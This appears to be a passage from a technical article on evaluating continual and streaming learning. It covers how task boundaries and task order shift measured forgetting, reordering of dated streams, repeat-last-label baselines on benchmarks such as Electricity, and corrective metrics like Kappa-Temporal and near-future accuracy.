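This measure would also correct the leakage in the news example, if the model remembered the same outcomes in both runs. The true improvement from 60% to 70% is a quarter of the possible 40 points, and the measured improvement from 80% to 85% is a quarter of the possible 20. In general, leakage multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by $1-m$, which cancels. But the estimate gets noisier as $m$ grows, because the model has fewer questions left to improve on.

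Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context was one of the simplest systems Asawa and colleagues tested, and it performed best, with a normalised gain of 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept notes instead. ACE, a dedicated memory system and the most expensive one tested, gained 8.6%. They also found that agents often kept early wrong assumptions about the database, even after feedback that their answers were incorrect.

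## How much do the task boundaries and the task order change the results?

Someone has to divide a dated record into tasks, and the choice of boundaries alone can change the measured forgetting. Suppose a target, such as the resting signal of an ageing sensor, rises by one unit a month, from 1 in the first month to 12 in the twelfth. A learner stores only the mean of its latest task and predicts that value for every input. Forgetting here is the rise in mean squared error on an old task since the learner finished training on it.

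With 12 one-month tasks, the learner ends up predicting 12. Its error has risen from 0 to 121 on the first month, from 0 to 100 on the second, and so on, and the average increase over the 11 old tasks is $506/11 = 46$. If each task lasts $L$ months, the means of neighbouring tasks are $L$ units apart, so forgetting on a task $k$ places back is $(kL)^2$. The average over all the old tasks is then $48 - 2L$.

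| Tasks | Months per task | Forgetting after one more task | Forgetting at the end | Forgetting at the end, if the learner remembers only the latest month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 46 | 46 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 44 | 50 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 40 | 58 |

Depending on the measure, the same 12 numbers therefore support the claim that finer cuts cause less forgetting (1 against 16) or more (46 against 40). The one-step measure compares different lengths of time, because it covers one month under the finest cut and four months under the coarsest.

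The last column shows results for a learner that ignores the task boundaries and remembers only the most recent month's value. Its predictions are the same under all three cuts, and so is its final error over the whole year, 42.2. But its measured forgetting rises from 46 to 58 as the cuts get coarser, mainly because the average leaves out the last task. With three tasks, the last one covers the four most recent months, on which the learner does best.

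### One network record, cut three ways

Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of comparison on real data in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*. They used 40 weeks of network traffic from a Czech university's internet provider and kept the 100 addresses with the densest records. A transformer received two days of measurements and predicted the average duration of connections in the next ten minutes. They kept the stream, the model and the training budget fixed and cut the record into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days, which gives about 31, 9 or 6 tasks. Each length is a whole number of weeks plus two days, so under every cut each task starts two days later in the week than the one before.

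The table shows mean squared errors, multiplied by 1,000, for four methods. Fine-tuning simply continues training on each new task. Experience replay mixes in stored examples from old tasks, elastic weight consolidation limits changes to weights that matter for old tasks, and Learning without Forgetting trains the model to keep giving its earlier outputs. A negative forgetting value means the model improved on old tasks.

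| Method | Error, 9 days | Error, 30 days | Error, 44 days | Forgetting, 9 days | Forgetting, 30 days | Forgetting, 44 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 12.58 | 10.58 | 30.38 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 5.71 |
| Experience replay | 13.04 | 10.88 | 30.88 | 0.20 | −0.01 | 2.15 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.43 | 10.77 | 26.95 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.27 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 12.57 | 10.52 | 27.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.54 |

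With 30-day tasks, fine-tuning forgets almost nothing and has the second-lowest error, so protection against forgetting seems unnecessary. But fine-tuning forgets a lot with 44-day tasks, and two of the three methods that protect against forgetting beat it by more than 10%. Elastic weight consolidation ranks last with 9-day tasks, third with 30-day tasks and first with 44-day tasks.

The changes in ranking are less certain than the changes in error. Elastic weight consolidation wins by only 0.09 at 44 days, and Filat and colleagues do not report how much the results vary over repeated training runs. The tests also differ in more than their boundaries. Each task holds out a tenth of its own data for testing, so the test examples differ across the three cuts. The researchers also divide the target by the largest value in each task's training data, so the unit of error changes with the cut.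 With only about six tasks, one difficult test period could account for the whole jump. For example, if five tasks had an error of 10 and the sixth had 130, the average would be 30.

Filat and colleagues also propose a way to compare two cuts before training any model. They first measure how far apart the data distributions of the tasks are, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other. The distances between consecutive tasks form a "plasticity profile", and those between tasks further apart form a "stability profile". In the rising-target example, the plasticity profile is eleven 1s for monthly tasks and two 4s for four-month tasks. The distance between cuts $\tau$ and $\sigma$ combines the differences between their two profiles:

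$$D_{\text{prof}}(\tau,\sigma) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{pl}}(\tau,\sigma)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{st}}(\tau,\sigma)^2}.$$

Averaged over the 100 addresses, this distance is 0.85 between the 9-day and 30-day cuts, 1.19 between 9 and 44 days, and 0.75 between 30 and 44 days. The errors Filat and colleagues report do not follow these distances, although they write that such structural differences predict how much the results vary. The error nearly triples between the 30-day and 44-day cuts, which are the closest pair, but is similar for the 9-day and 30-day cuts, which are further apart.

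A related measure, Boundary-Profile Sensitivity, is the average profile distance after moving each boundary at random by up to a day. It is 0.12 for 9-day tasks, 0.08 for 30-day tasks and 0.06 for 44-day tasks, and the ranking stayed the same when the researchers shifted all the boundaries by two days. The values differ partly because a day is 11% of a 9-day task but only 2% of a 44-day one. A high value can indicate that a boundary lies close to an abrupt change, but the 44-day split had the lowest sensitivity and by far the highest errors.

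### Separating the stream, the cut and the learner

Reported forgetting depends on the data, where researchers place the task boundaries, and what the learner does at each boundary. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* that researchers often don't make clear which of the three they are describing. For example, "task similarity" can mean the distance between two stretches of data, which changes with the boundaries, or the overlap between a particular network's internal representations of them.

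Korte and colleagues predict that if a learner's updates ignore the boundaries, moving the boundaries will change its forgetting score but not its loss on each example. The learner that remembers only the latest month behaves this way. Many methods do use the boundaries. At each boundary, elastic weight consolidation calculates its importance weights and Learning without Forgetting saves a copy of the old model. Korte and colleagues consider the network-traffic results consistent with their prediction, but those results do not test it, because even the fine-tuned model went through each task's data repeatedly before moving on. The boundaries therefore determined which examples it trained on together.

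One experiment uses two small neural networks. The weights of a "teacher" network change gradually along a fixed path, and a "student" network learns to reproduce its outputs. The student always gets 10,000 training examples, divided among 5, 10 or 50 tasks. The researchers then test it on every task. With more tasks, the student did worse on parts of the path that were unlike the end and better on parts that resembled the end, even when it had seen them much earlier.

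The student's results show the effect of sampling a changing process more or less densely, which is not quite the same as the effect of the task boundaries. Each task takes all its examples from a single point on the teacher's path, so a stream of five tasks leaves out everything between those five points. Dividing a real record into a few long tasks keeps all the data and puts more change inside each task.

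Korte and colleagues also checked what 14 benchmarks specify. For Split CIFAR-100, researchers commonly vary the number of classes per task and draw the grouping and the order at random for each run, so two papers that report results on it may have used different sequences. Random grouping also leaves unspecified how similar the classes in a task are. Only LIBERO, a set of robot-manipulation tasks, specifies which factors stay fixed and which vary within each of its suites. None of the 14 varies the abruptness of change independently of whether the data come in blocks.

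How the data is grouped can change the results a great deal. Korte and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Jhajj and Lin in which dividing a knowledge graph by relation type caused about 9.8 percentage points more forgetting than dividing it at random. They also cite 2024 work by Ibrahim and others in which continued training of language models matched full retraining when a new corpus arrived as a mixture of domains, but gave poor results when the same corpus arrived one domain at a time.

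### How much does the order matter?

Five tasks can come in $5! = 120$ orders, few enough to try them all. *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* (Nag, Raghavan and Narayanan, 2026) does so for Split MNIST and 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts on 20 subjects. It also tries all six orders of three tasks made from Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations. The table gives the mean final accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over orders in brackets. The model did not receive the task number in any of these tests.

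| Method | Split MNIST | 20 Newsgroups | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | 79.3 (9.8) | 48.5 (11.1) | 65.2 (9.7) |
| Experience replay | 89.3 (5.5) | 54.4 (9.8) | 68.5 (7.8) |
| Strong experience replay | 88.5 (5.6) | 58.2 (8.4) | 72.5 (6.8) |
| iCaRL | 93.2 (4.8) | 60.5 (7.5) | 74.8 (6.2) |
| Strong experience replay with their method | 95.6 (1.8) | 64.5 (5.6) | 78.3 (4.2) |

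These spreads are large compared with the differences between methods. On Split MNIST, iCaRL is on average 4.7 points better than strong experience replay. If two research groups each tested one of these methods on a single random order, the worse method would score higher about a quarter of the time, assuming roughly normal spreads. With ten random orders each, the chance drops to about 2%. The 120 orders all use the same five pairs of digits, and if the pairs can vary too, there are 113,400 possible sequences.

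The paper also reports standard deviations for 200 random orders of Split CIFAR-100, but these probably measure the spread across tasks rather than across orders. For elastic weight consolidation, the mean is 12.5% and the standard deviation 23.5. If that were the spread across orders, some orders would have to reach accuracies far above what this method normally achieves. A model that scores 83% on its latest task and just under 5% on each of the nine older ones would have this mean and standard deviation across its ten tasks. For another method, the paper describes the same CIFAR-100 figure as a standard deviation per task.

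Nag and colleagues' method reduces the spread partly by choosing some of the task order. It waits until it has two tasks, trains on them in both orders, keeps the better model and merges it into a second one that changes more slowly. On Split MNIST, this took about four times as long as strong experience replay alone. The method suits a team that already has a backlog of tasks. In a dated stream, the learner would have to delay training on the first task until the second arrived, and might then learn the later one first.

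Trying many orders once each has another limitation, because results also vary when someone trains twice on the same order. If $Z$ is a method's score and $o$ the order, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Z) = \mathbb{E}_o[\operatorname{Var}(Z \mid o)] + \operatorname{Var}_o(\mathbb{E}[Z \mid o]).$$

Results vary partly because of chance in training and partly because of the task order. In *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimated both effects. Their models predict where a road user will be at the end of a short period, and each of the four tasks is a different kind of road layout. They trained four methods on all 24 task orders, three times each, for 288 runs.

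Two of their measures are the average error on each task just after learning it, and backward transfer, the later change in error on old tasks. They calculated each measure for two kinds of error, the distance from the true endpoint and the rate of misses, which gave four scores. Task order accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation in these scores, and the choice of method for only 1% to 3%. Which task came first accounted for 90% to 99% of the order effect. The next table gives the averages over all methods, in metres. Here, negative backward transfer means improvement.

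| First task | Training records | Error on it after the first round | Average error just after learning each task | Backward transfer | Final error on all four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban merge | 5,378 | 21.52 | 6.25 | −12.23 | 1.28 |
| Highway merge | 50,905 | 2.77 | 1.81 | −0.12 | 1.52 |
| Intersection | 134,269 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.52 | 1.50 |
| Roundabout | 103,540 | 1.32 | 1.45 | 0.54 | 1.48 |

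The urban merge has 10 to 25 times fewer records than the other tasks, and a model that starts with it from scratch learns it very badly. Its size may not be the only reason, because it is also the most unusual task in terms of speed. The bad start raises the average error just after learning, and it makes backward transfer look excellent because the model later recovers. Still, the orders that begin with the urban merge have the lowest final error.

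The formula for backward transfer exaggerates the effect. Li, Lin and colleagues average the change over all earlier tasks after each round, and then average over the rounds. With four tasks, the first one gets a weight of

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3}\right) = \frac{11}{18} \approx 0.61.$$

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's version, which is computed only at the end of the stream, gives each of the three old tasks a weight of 0.33.

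When the six orders that start with the urban merge are excluded, task order explains only 19% to 40% of the variation, and chance in training explains more than order does for three of the four scores. Many apparent changes in ranking are also due to chance. For example, two orders that differ only in their last two tasks gave opposite rankings of the four methods by average error just after learning. Both orders start with the urban merge, and the rankings mostly reflect how badly each run happened to learn that first task, before the orders differ.

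The methods differ much more clearly in final error. SyReM, which rehearses selected old examples and restricts updates that would worsen performance on them, averaged 1.08 metres, against 1.43 for the next best. In 17 of the 24 orders, its lead over the runner-up was larger than the typical variation between training runs. Li, Lin and colleagues recommend that benchmarks state which orders they average over, give results separately for each starting task, and report final error as well as an average that leaves out the first round. These recommendations seem right, although the size of the starting effect was measured on one set of four tasks of very unequal size. Split MNIST has tasks of nearly equal size, so a bad start on a tiny task can't explain the spread that Nag and colleagues found there.

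### Can distances between tasks predict a good order?

If the distances between consecutive tasks explained the effect of order, researchers could estimate a sequence's difficulty without training on it. Li, Lin and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance between the speeds in each pair of tasks. It is 3.25 metres per second between the urban and highway merges, 1.74 between the highway merge and the intersection, and 1.36 between the intersection and the roundabout. The total path length in that order is 6.35 metres per second.

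The reverse order has the same path length because these distances are symmetrical. But the average error just after learning is 6.9 metres in the forward order and 1.1 metres in reverse, so path length does not capture the most important difference between the two sequences.

They also tried a measure that depends on the direction of the task order. For four tasks, it is half the difference between the last distance and the first. Its rank correlation with the same average error was −0.64, so orders with a large first distance tended to have higher error. The position of the urban merge alone correlated more strongly, at −0.77, and controlling for that position reduced the measure's correlation to −0.23. The researchers had picked the measure after testing 300 candidates against these same results, and the correlation changed sign when they used acceleration instead of speed. They conclude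 that the measure mainly reflects where the smallest task comes in the order.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence Transferability and Task Order Selection in Continual Learning*, use the model's features to score task sequences. Their forward score estimates how useful the features learned up to each task are for the next one, averaged over the sequence. Their reverse score estimates how useful the final model's features are for the earlier tasks, again as an average. Over 20 random orders of three image benchmarks, the correlation with final accuracy ranged from 0.36 to 0.93 for the forward score and from 0.41 to 0.98 for the reverse score, depending on the method and the number of stored images.

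These scores require training the model on the whole sequence first, so they help explain a result more than predict it. To choose an order in advance, Nguyen and colleagues train a small model on each task separately and estimate how well it would transfer to every other task. They then repeatedly pick the task that transfers worst to those remaining, because they expect learning hard tasks early to make later transfer easier. This order gave higher accuracy than random orders on Split CIFAR-100.

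They argue that when a team accumulates tasks and trains on them in batches, chronological order may not be the best choice. They suggest that their random baseline could represent sorting by time of arrival, but CIFAR-100 has no arrival times, so the experiment can't show how a real chronological order would compare. A team that only wants the best final model has no reason to train in date order. However, results from a chosen order no longer show how a model would have performed as the data arrived.

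### Reordering a dated stream without destroying its drift

Test-then-train evaluation usually goes through a dated stream once, in its original order. It therefore measures how well a model adapts to changes at the times they occurred in that stream, while its users want to know how the model would cope if similar changes came at other times. Shuffling all the examples would create many new streams, but it would also remove the drift.

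Žliobaitė (2014), in *Controlled permutations for testing adaptive learning models*, proposes changing the order of the examples while keeping those that were close in time close together, so that the stream still passes through different local distributions. The method's three versions vary the time, speed and shape of the changes in distribution.

- To vary the timing, a builder can cut the stream into long blocks and rearrange them.
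- To vary the speed, the builder can move a random half of the examples to the end without changing their relative order. The stream then runs through its changes twice, each time at double speed.
- To vary the shape, the builder can swap examples that are near each other, which turns an abrupt change into a more gradual one.

The code that accompanies *Controlled Permutations for Testing Adaptive Classifiers* (Žliobaitė, 2011), the earlier conference version, includes a measure called average neighbour distance. It is the average distance, in the original order, between examples that are next to each other after reordering. For a stream of 10,000 examples, the average is 1 before any change, about 4 after rearranging ten equal blocks at random, and about 3,300 after a full shuffle. By this measure, moving blocks preserves nearly all of the local structure.

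Rearranging the blocks does not preserve the history, however. Suppose the 12 months of the rising target now come in the order 9 to 12, 1 to 4, 5 to 8, and a model always predicts the previous month's value. In the original order, its mean squared error is 1. In the new order, it makes the same small errors except at one jump from 12 down to 1, which raises its mean squared error to 11.9. A full shuffle would give 26 on average. The new order turns a slow, steady drift into an abrupt one. If the drift came from an ageing sensor, the stream would now show that ageing suddenly reversed.

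Whether a rearranged stream is realistic depends on the kind of change. Blocks of weekday and weekend traffic, or spells of warm and cold weather within a season, could plausibly have come in another order. Sensor ageing, the spread of a new product and the growth of a language can't run backwards. For those changes, results on rearranged blocks show whether a method's lead depends on when the jumps occur, but the rearrangement itself creates many of the jumps.

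### Dated texts out of order

Researchers who study text streams have often rearranged records much more freely, because they rarely know where the drifts are. Garcia, Abilio and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Drift Adaptation in Text Stream Mining Settings*, reviewed 48 papers and found only two whose datasets had labelled drifts. One used drifts that researchers had created artificially, and the other used tweets about a football match, where the mood of the tweets changed when a team scored.

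Several of the reviewed papers placed topics one after another and counted each new topic as a drift. Another paper, on detecting fake reviews, sorted Yelp reviews by date, cut them into five partitions and reordered them. In one set-up, the classifier apparently trained on the first and third periods and was then tested on the second, fourth and fifth. Garcia and colleagues consider both approaches unrealistic.

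The objection is especially strong for fake reviews, because their writers change their style to get past current detectors, and later fakes are partly a response to earlier ones. If a model is trained on reviews from 2015 and tested on reviews from 2012, its training data already reflects those changes. It may do well on the 2012 reviews for that reason, or badly because the older style is unfamiliar, and neither result shows how it would have performed in 2012.

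*Methods for Generating Drift in Text Streams* (2024) includes time-slice removal, a milder intervention for dated texts. The builder deletes a period from the middle of the stream, so that the texts before and after it become adjacent. Deleting months 5 to 8, for example, makes the rising target jump from 4 to 9. The builder knows where this jump is, and the texts stay in chronological order. But the stream loses any changes that occurred during the missing months, and gradual change within the remaining periods still has no known drift point.

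### Error bars or history?

The case for using many task orders is strongest when no order is more realistic than another. In Split MNIST, there is no real-world reason for a model to learn the digits 0 and 1 before 8 and 9, so averaging over random orders loses nothing, and a result from a single order depends partly on luck. The same applies to how classes are grouped into tasks.

A dated stream is different because its order is part of what the test is supposed to represent. Averaging over rearranged versions narrows the error bar, but the result estimates how a method would perform if the same periods could have come in any sequence. Repeating the training with new random seeds keeps the history intact but measures only the variance caused by the seeds. Someone could train a model ten times on one unusual decade and get very consistent results that would not hold for the next decade.

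Researchers can vary a stream without changing its order. They can move the task boundaries, as Filat and colleagues did when they shifted them by two days, and check whether the same method still performs best. They can also start the stream at different dates. The best option is to use several records of the same kind of process, such as different hospitals, sensors or network addresses, each in its own order. These records are not fully independent, since a holiday or a power cut can affect all 100 addresses at one provider on the same day, but they show how results vary between histories that actually occurred.

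## Can a method score well without adapting to drift?

Keeping a stream in its original order preserves its history, but also its runs of identical labels. For example, a storm may delay many flights in a row, or a tourist may upload twenty photographs of the same cathedral. When neighbouring examples often share a label, a model can do well in test-then-train evaluation by predicting recent labels, without learning anything about the inputs or detecting drift.

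### Repeating the last label

The simplest method of this kind ignores the inputs and always predicts that the next label will equal the last one. If class $i$ makes up a share $P(i)$ of the stream and follows itself with probability $P(i \mid i)$, the accuracy of this baseline is

$$p_{per} = \sum_i P(i)\,P(i \mid i).$$

If the labels are independent of one another, $P(i \mid i) = P(i)$ and the accuracy is $\sum_i P(i)^2$, which is never higher than the accuracy of always predicting the most common class.

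The labels in Electricity, probably the dataset that stream miners use most, are far from independent. The dataset has 45,312 half-hourly records from the New South Wales electricity market, from May 1996 to December 1998. The task is to predict whether the price is up or down relative to its average over the last 24 hours. Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, pointed out that 58% of the labels are "down", so a baseline that predicts the previous label would score $0.58^2 + 0.42^2 = 51\%$ if the labels were independent. It actually scores 85.3% because labels tend to repeat. Bifet, Read and colleagues (2013), in *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them*, report that "down" follows "down" 87% of the time and "up" follows "up" 83% of the time.

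The definition of the label makes such runs likely. If the price is above its 24-hour moving average at 6 pm, it is usually still above it at 6:30, and the averages at those two times share 47 of their 48 half-hourly prices.

Souza and colleagues compared the baseline with a naive Bayes classifier that uses DDM, the detector that raises an alarm when errors increase. The table shows the percentage accuracy of both methods on three popular streams. The first column gives the accuracy expected from the baseline if the labels were independent.

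| Stream | Expected if independent | Repeating the last label | Naive Bayes with DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 51 | 85.3 | 81.2 |
| Covertype | about 38 | 95.1 | 88.0 |
| Poker-hand (MOA's version) | 43 | 74.5 | 62.0 |

The drift-aware classifier loses on all three. More powerful methods can do better, but many published ones did not. *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data* (2014), by Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues, lists 18 published accuracies on Electricity, and only six beat the baseline. The highest, 89.6%, was measured on a subset of the data.

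### Covertype and Poker-hand

Covertype describes 581,012 squares of forest in Colorado, each 30 metres wide, and the task is to predict the type of tree cover. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) notes that the file is in geographic order. The next example is therefore often a nearby square with the same trees, so a baseline that repeats the last label scores well. Reading the same map in a different order would change the runs of identical labels and the baseline's score.

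Poker-hand has an even stranger order. Each of its 1,025,010 examples is a hand of five cards, and the label is the kind of hand, such as a pair or a flush. Hands from a shuffled deck are independent. About 50% of hands contain nothing of value and 42% contain one pair, so two neighbouring hands should match about $0.50^2 + 0.42^2 \approx 43\%$ of the time. They do in the original file, but in the version on MOA's website, which the site describes as normalised, the baseline scores about 75%. Souza and colleagues found that the values had not really been normalised and that the hands had been reordered, for which they could find no explanation.

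This accident makes Poker-hand a useful control. The rules of poker never change, so the same cards always get the same label. Reordering the hands can change $P(Y)$ and $P(X)$ along the stream, but it can't create real drift. If forgetting old hands raises a method's accuracy, the reason must be something other than outdated labels.

### Kappa-Temporal

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, but repeating the last label still scores well on Electricity. This baseline predicts "up" and "down" in the right proportions, so chance agreement is 51% and kappa is $(0.853-0.513)/(1-0.513) = 0.70$. On the insect streams, Gower-Winter and Krempl removed most of the baseline's advantage by calculating kappa separately for every 50 examples. This would probably help much less on Electricity, where a run of identical labels lasts about three and a half hours on average. Fifty half-hourly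 records contain about seven runs, and the baseline is wrong only when a new run starts.

Bifet, Read and colleagues therefore proposed to measure a classifier against the baseline itself. The later paper by Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues calls this measure Kappa-Temporal:

$$\kappa_{per} = \frac{p - p_{per}}{1 - p_{per}},$$

where $p$ is the classifier's accuracy. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that only equals the baseline scores 0. For naive Bayes with DDM on Electricity,

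$$\kappa_{per} = \frac{0.8123 - 0.8533}{1 - 0.8533} = \frac{-0.0410}{0.1467} = -0.28.$$

$\kappa_{per}$ equals 1 minus the ratio of the two error rates, so this value means that the classifier makes 28% more errors than a rule that ignores the input features. The same calculation gives a $\kappa_{per}$ of −1.43 on Covertype and −0.49 on Poker-hand.

Kappa-Temporal can mislead too. The Ozone dataset records daily air measurements in Texas, and only 3% of its days have high ozone. Always predicting a normal day is right 97% of the time, while repeating the last label is right about 95% of the time. The constant prediction therefore gets a Kappa-Temporal of $0.02/0.05 = 0.4$ without any skill. For this reason, Žliobaitė and colleagues recommend a combined measure,

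$$\kappa^{+} = \sqrt{\max(0,\kappa)\,\max(0,\kappa_{per})},$$

which is zero unless a classifier beats both chance agreement and the last label.

Souza and colleagues call Kappa-Temporal a palliative because it corrects the score but leaves the dataset unchanged. They also consider it a poor fit for methods that work without true labels, because its baseline needs the previous label for each prediction.

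### Why false alarms raise accuracy

Runs of identical labels also distort tests of drift detectors. Žliobaitė imagined a classifier that ignores its inputs and predicts the most common label since its last restart. A detector restarts it at random. If the detector never fires, the classifier always predicts "down" and scores 58% on Electricity. If the detector fires after every example, the classifier always predicts the previous label and scores 85%. Between these extremes, accuracy rises with the number of alarms, even though the alarms are unrelated to drift.

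Žliobaitė and colleagues then tested this with real classifiers. They replaced DDM's alarms with random ones, at least 30 examples apart, and ran the classifier on three versions of Electricity and Covertype:

- the original stream;
- a version that keeps the order of the labels but shuffles the inputs within each class;
- a fully shuffled version.

Increasing the number of random alarms raised accuracy in the first two versions and lowered it in the third. In the second version, each class looks the same from beginning to end, so the gain comes from the order of the labels alone. A classifier that restarted a few dozen examples ago has seen mostly the labels of the current run, so it tends to predict them again.

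Whether the second version is free of drift depends partly on how drift is defined. A run of "up" labels can count as dependence between neighbours or as a short-lived change in $P(Y)$, and we can't tell from the labels alone which description is right. Either way, following the runs is not evidence that a method can cope with a new relation between inputs and labels.

*Naïve Approaches to Deal With Concept Drifts* (Almeida, Oliveira and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar comparison on more streams, including synthetic ones with known drifts. The next table gives the average accuracy of a Hoeffding tree, in percent, under three alarm policies. For random alarms, it gives the accuracy at the best alarm rate they tried.

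| Stream | No alarms | Random alarms | DDM's alarms | Repeating the last label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAGGER (synthetic, abrupt drifts) | 86.2 | 94.7 | 99.6 | 62.0 |
| Electricity | 79.2 | 83.2 | 85.4 | 85.3 |
| Covertype | 80.3 | 86.9 | 87.4 | 95.1 |
| Poker-hand | 76.1 | 78.5 | 72.7 | 74.5 |

On STAGGER, where the labelling rule really changes, DDM clearly beats random restarts, so the detector works. The last label is also a poor predictor of the next one there. On Covertype, random restarts achieve nearly all of DDM's improvement. On Poker-hand, they improve the tree by more than two points even though the old examples' labels are still correct. The best restart rate there was 4%, or one restart every 25 hands on average, which leaves the tree little time to learn how hands are classified.

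Almeida and colleagues also tested Leveraging Bagging, a set of Hoeffding trees that replaces its worst member after an alarm. On Electricity, it scored 89.8% with its own detector and 90.0% with random alarms. Well-timed alarms added nothing there, so its lead over the baseline must come from combining trees. On Covertype and Poker-hand, its own detector raised its score by 4 and 8 points, respectively. Since Poker-hand has no real drift, the useful alarms probably marked changes in the mix of hands.

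### Three datasets, three conclusions

Researchers who know about runs of labels can still get misleading results because of the streams they choose. Souza and colleagues reviewed more than 150 papers and found only about 15 real datasets in common use, and many evaluations use three or fewer. To show how this can mislead, they compared two detectors, DDM and CUSUM (which adds up small deviations until the total passes a limit), each with a naive Bayes classifier.

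| Datasets chosen | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|
| Covertype, gas sensors, Ozone | DDM is better |
| Nebraska weather, network intrusions, Luxembourg internet use | The two are about equal |
| Indoor sensors, Airlines, Poker-hand | CUSUM is better |

A paper with any one of these rows would look complete. This can happen without anyone cheating. If two detectors were equally good and each had an even chance of winning on any dataset, one or the other would win on all three datasets in a paper a quarter of the time. Souza and colleagues describe 16 popular datasets, which allow 560 choices of three.

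Different detectors win on Covertype and Poker-hand, though both datasets have strong label repetition and neither is in chronological order. So repetition doesn't always favour the same detector. Subtracting the baseline from each score would not change which detector wins on a given stream.

### Photographs that arrive in groups

The large image streams in upload order have the same weakness. *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) tested a "blind" classifier on Continual Google Landmarks and CLOC. The classifier predicts the most common of the last $K$ labels without using the images.

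On the landmarks, the best choice was $K = 1$, which is the repeat-last-label baseline. It scored 50%, while a random guess among the 10,788 landmarks would be right about 0.01% of the time. On CLOC, which has about 700 regions, the best choice was $K = 10$, and it scored 17%. Hammoud and colleagues put random performance on CLOC at 2%. Uniform guessing would score only about 0.14%, so their figure may reflect that some regions are much more common than others.

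They then built a neural network, OverAdapt, that was likely to exploit the same pattern. It trains only the last layer, using fixed image features from a network pretrained on Instagram photographs. Each update uses only the most recent images. After a batch with many pictures of the Eiffel Tower, an update raises the Eiffel Tower's score for almost any image, which helps if the next batch contains more pictures of it.

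The table compares OverAdapt with two variants that train the whole network. "Retained" is the final model's accuracy on held-out images from the entire stream. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Online, Landmarks | Online, CLOC | Retained, Landmarks | Retained, CLOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind classifier | 50 | 17 | – | – |
| OverAdapt: latest images, last layer only | 82 | 27 | 5 | 1 |
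| Latest images, whole network | 78 | 24 | 7 | 1 |
| Random past images, whole network | 34 | 14 | 42 | 18 |

OverAdapt beat the best earlier method on the landmarks by more than 30 points of online accuracy, but by the end it had forgotten almost everything. Both results came mainly from training on the latest images rather than from its special pretraining, since the variant in the third row started from ordinary ImageNet weights and behaved nearly the same.

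However, OverAdapt must have used the images as well as repeating labels, because it scored 32 points above the blind classifier on the landmarks. It probably used them to decide which of the recent landmarks a new picture shows, which is still a form of recognition, though much easier than choosing among all 10,788 landmarks.

### Testing slightly further ahead

Hammoud and colleagues propose a different score, near-future accuracy. After training on example $t$, the model skips the next $S$ examples and predicts the one after them:

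$$a_t = \mathbb{1}\{f_{\theta_t}(x_{t+1+S}) = y_{t+1+S}\}.$$

The score is the running average of $a_t$, and $S = 0$ gives ordinary online accuracy. The chosen $S$ was the smallest at which the blind classifier did no better than chance, to keep the distribution as close as possible to the latest training data. This was 256 images on the landmarks dataset and 16,384 on CLOC, where the gap is on average a little more than one day of uploads.

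The ranking reversed. Both methods that trained on the latest images fell steeply, by about 70% on the landmarks, while those that trained on random past images scored about the same as before and took the lead. CosineFC did best in a further comparison of five methods, in which any method that needed training used random past images. It labels an image by the angle between its features and a learned direction for each class, and its designers had not intended it for online use. With several updates per batch, it reached 38% on the landmarks and 16% on CLOC, and it retained 77% on the landmarks. When the budget allowed only one update per batch, the nearest-neighbour method from Prabhu and colleagues scored highest on the landmarks, at 29%.

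Hammoud and colleagues conclude that retaining old knowledge is the key to adapting well. This is convincing for landmarks, which rarely change their names, but it would not hold for the insect streams, where examples from other temperatures made a classifier worse. Even on the landmarks, better retention did not always bring better adaptation. Batches that mixed recent and random past images in equal parts gave about the same near-future accuracy as purely random ones, but worse retention.

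A model that never updates could have high near-future accuracy if the stream hardly drifts, so a high value doesn't prove adaptation without a frozen model for comparison. A gap also doesn't always remove the repetition in the labels. On Electricity, the correlation between labels fades over a few hours but peaks again after 48 records, or one day, because consumption follows a daily cycle. A gap of exactly one day would therefore restore some of the baseline's advantage.

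### When is repetition a real signal?

A forecaster who knows that the price was high half an hour ago would be foolish to ignore it. Žliobaitė and colleagues make this argument formally. If the last label is available and informative, the best prediction maximises $P(y_t \mid X_t, y_{t-1})$, and a classifier that estimates only $P(y_t \mid X_t)$ discards evidence. They give a simple correction. For each class $i$,

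$$P(y_t = i \mid X_t, y_{t-1}) \propto \frac{P(i \mid y_{t-1})}{P(i)}\,P(i \mid X_t).$$

Suppose that, based on the inputs alone, the probability of "up" for some half-hour on Electricity is 40%, but the last label was "up". The weight for "up" is $(0.83/0.42) \times 0.40 = 0.79$, and the weight for "down" is $(0.17/0.58) \times 0.60 = 0.18$. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights give "up" a probability of 82%. The last label has changed the prediction from "down" to "up", and such changes are usually correct.

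This correction, and a simpler one that adds recent labels to the inputs, greatly improved ordinary stream classifiers on Electricity and Covertype. But the improved classifiers mostly matched the baseline or only slightly beat it, so on these streams the original inputs add little information beyond the last label.

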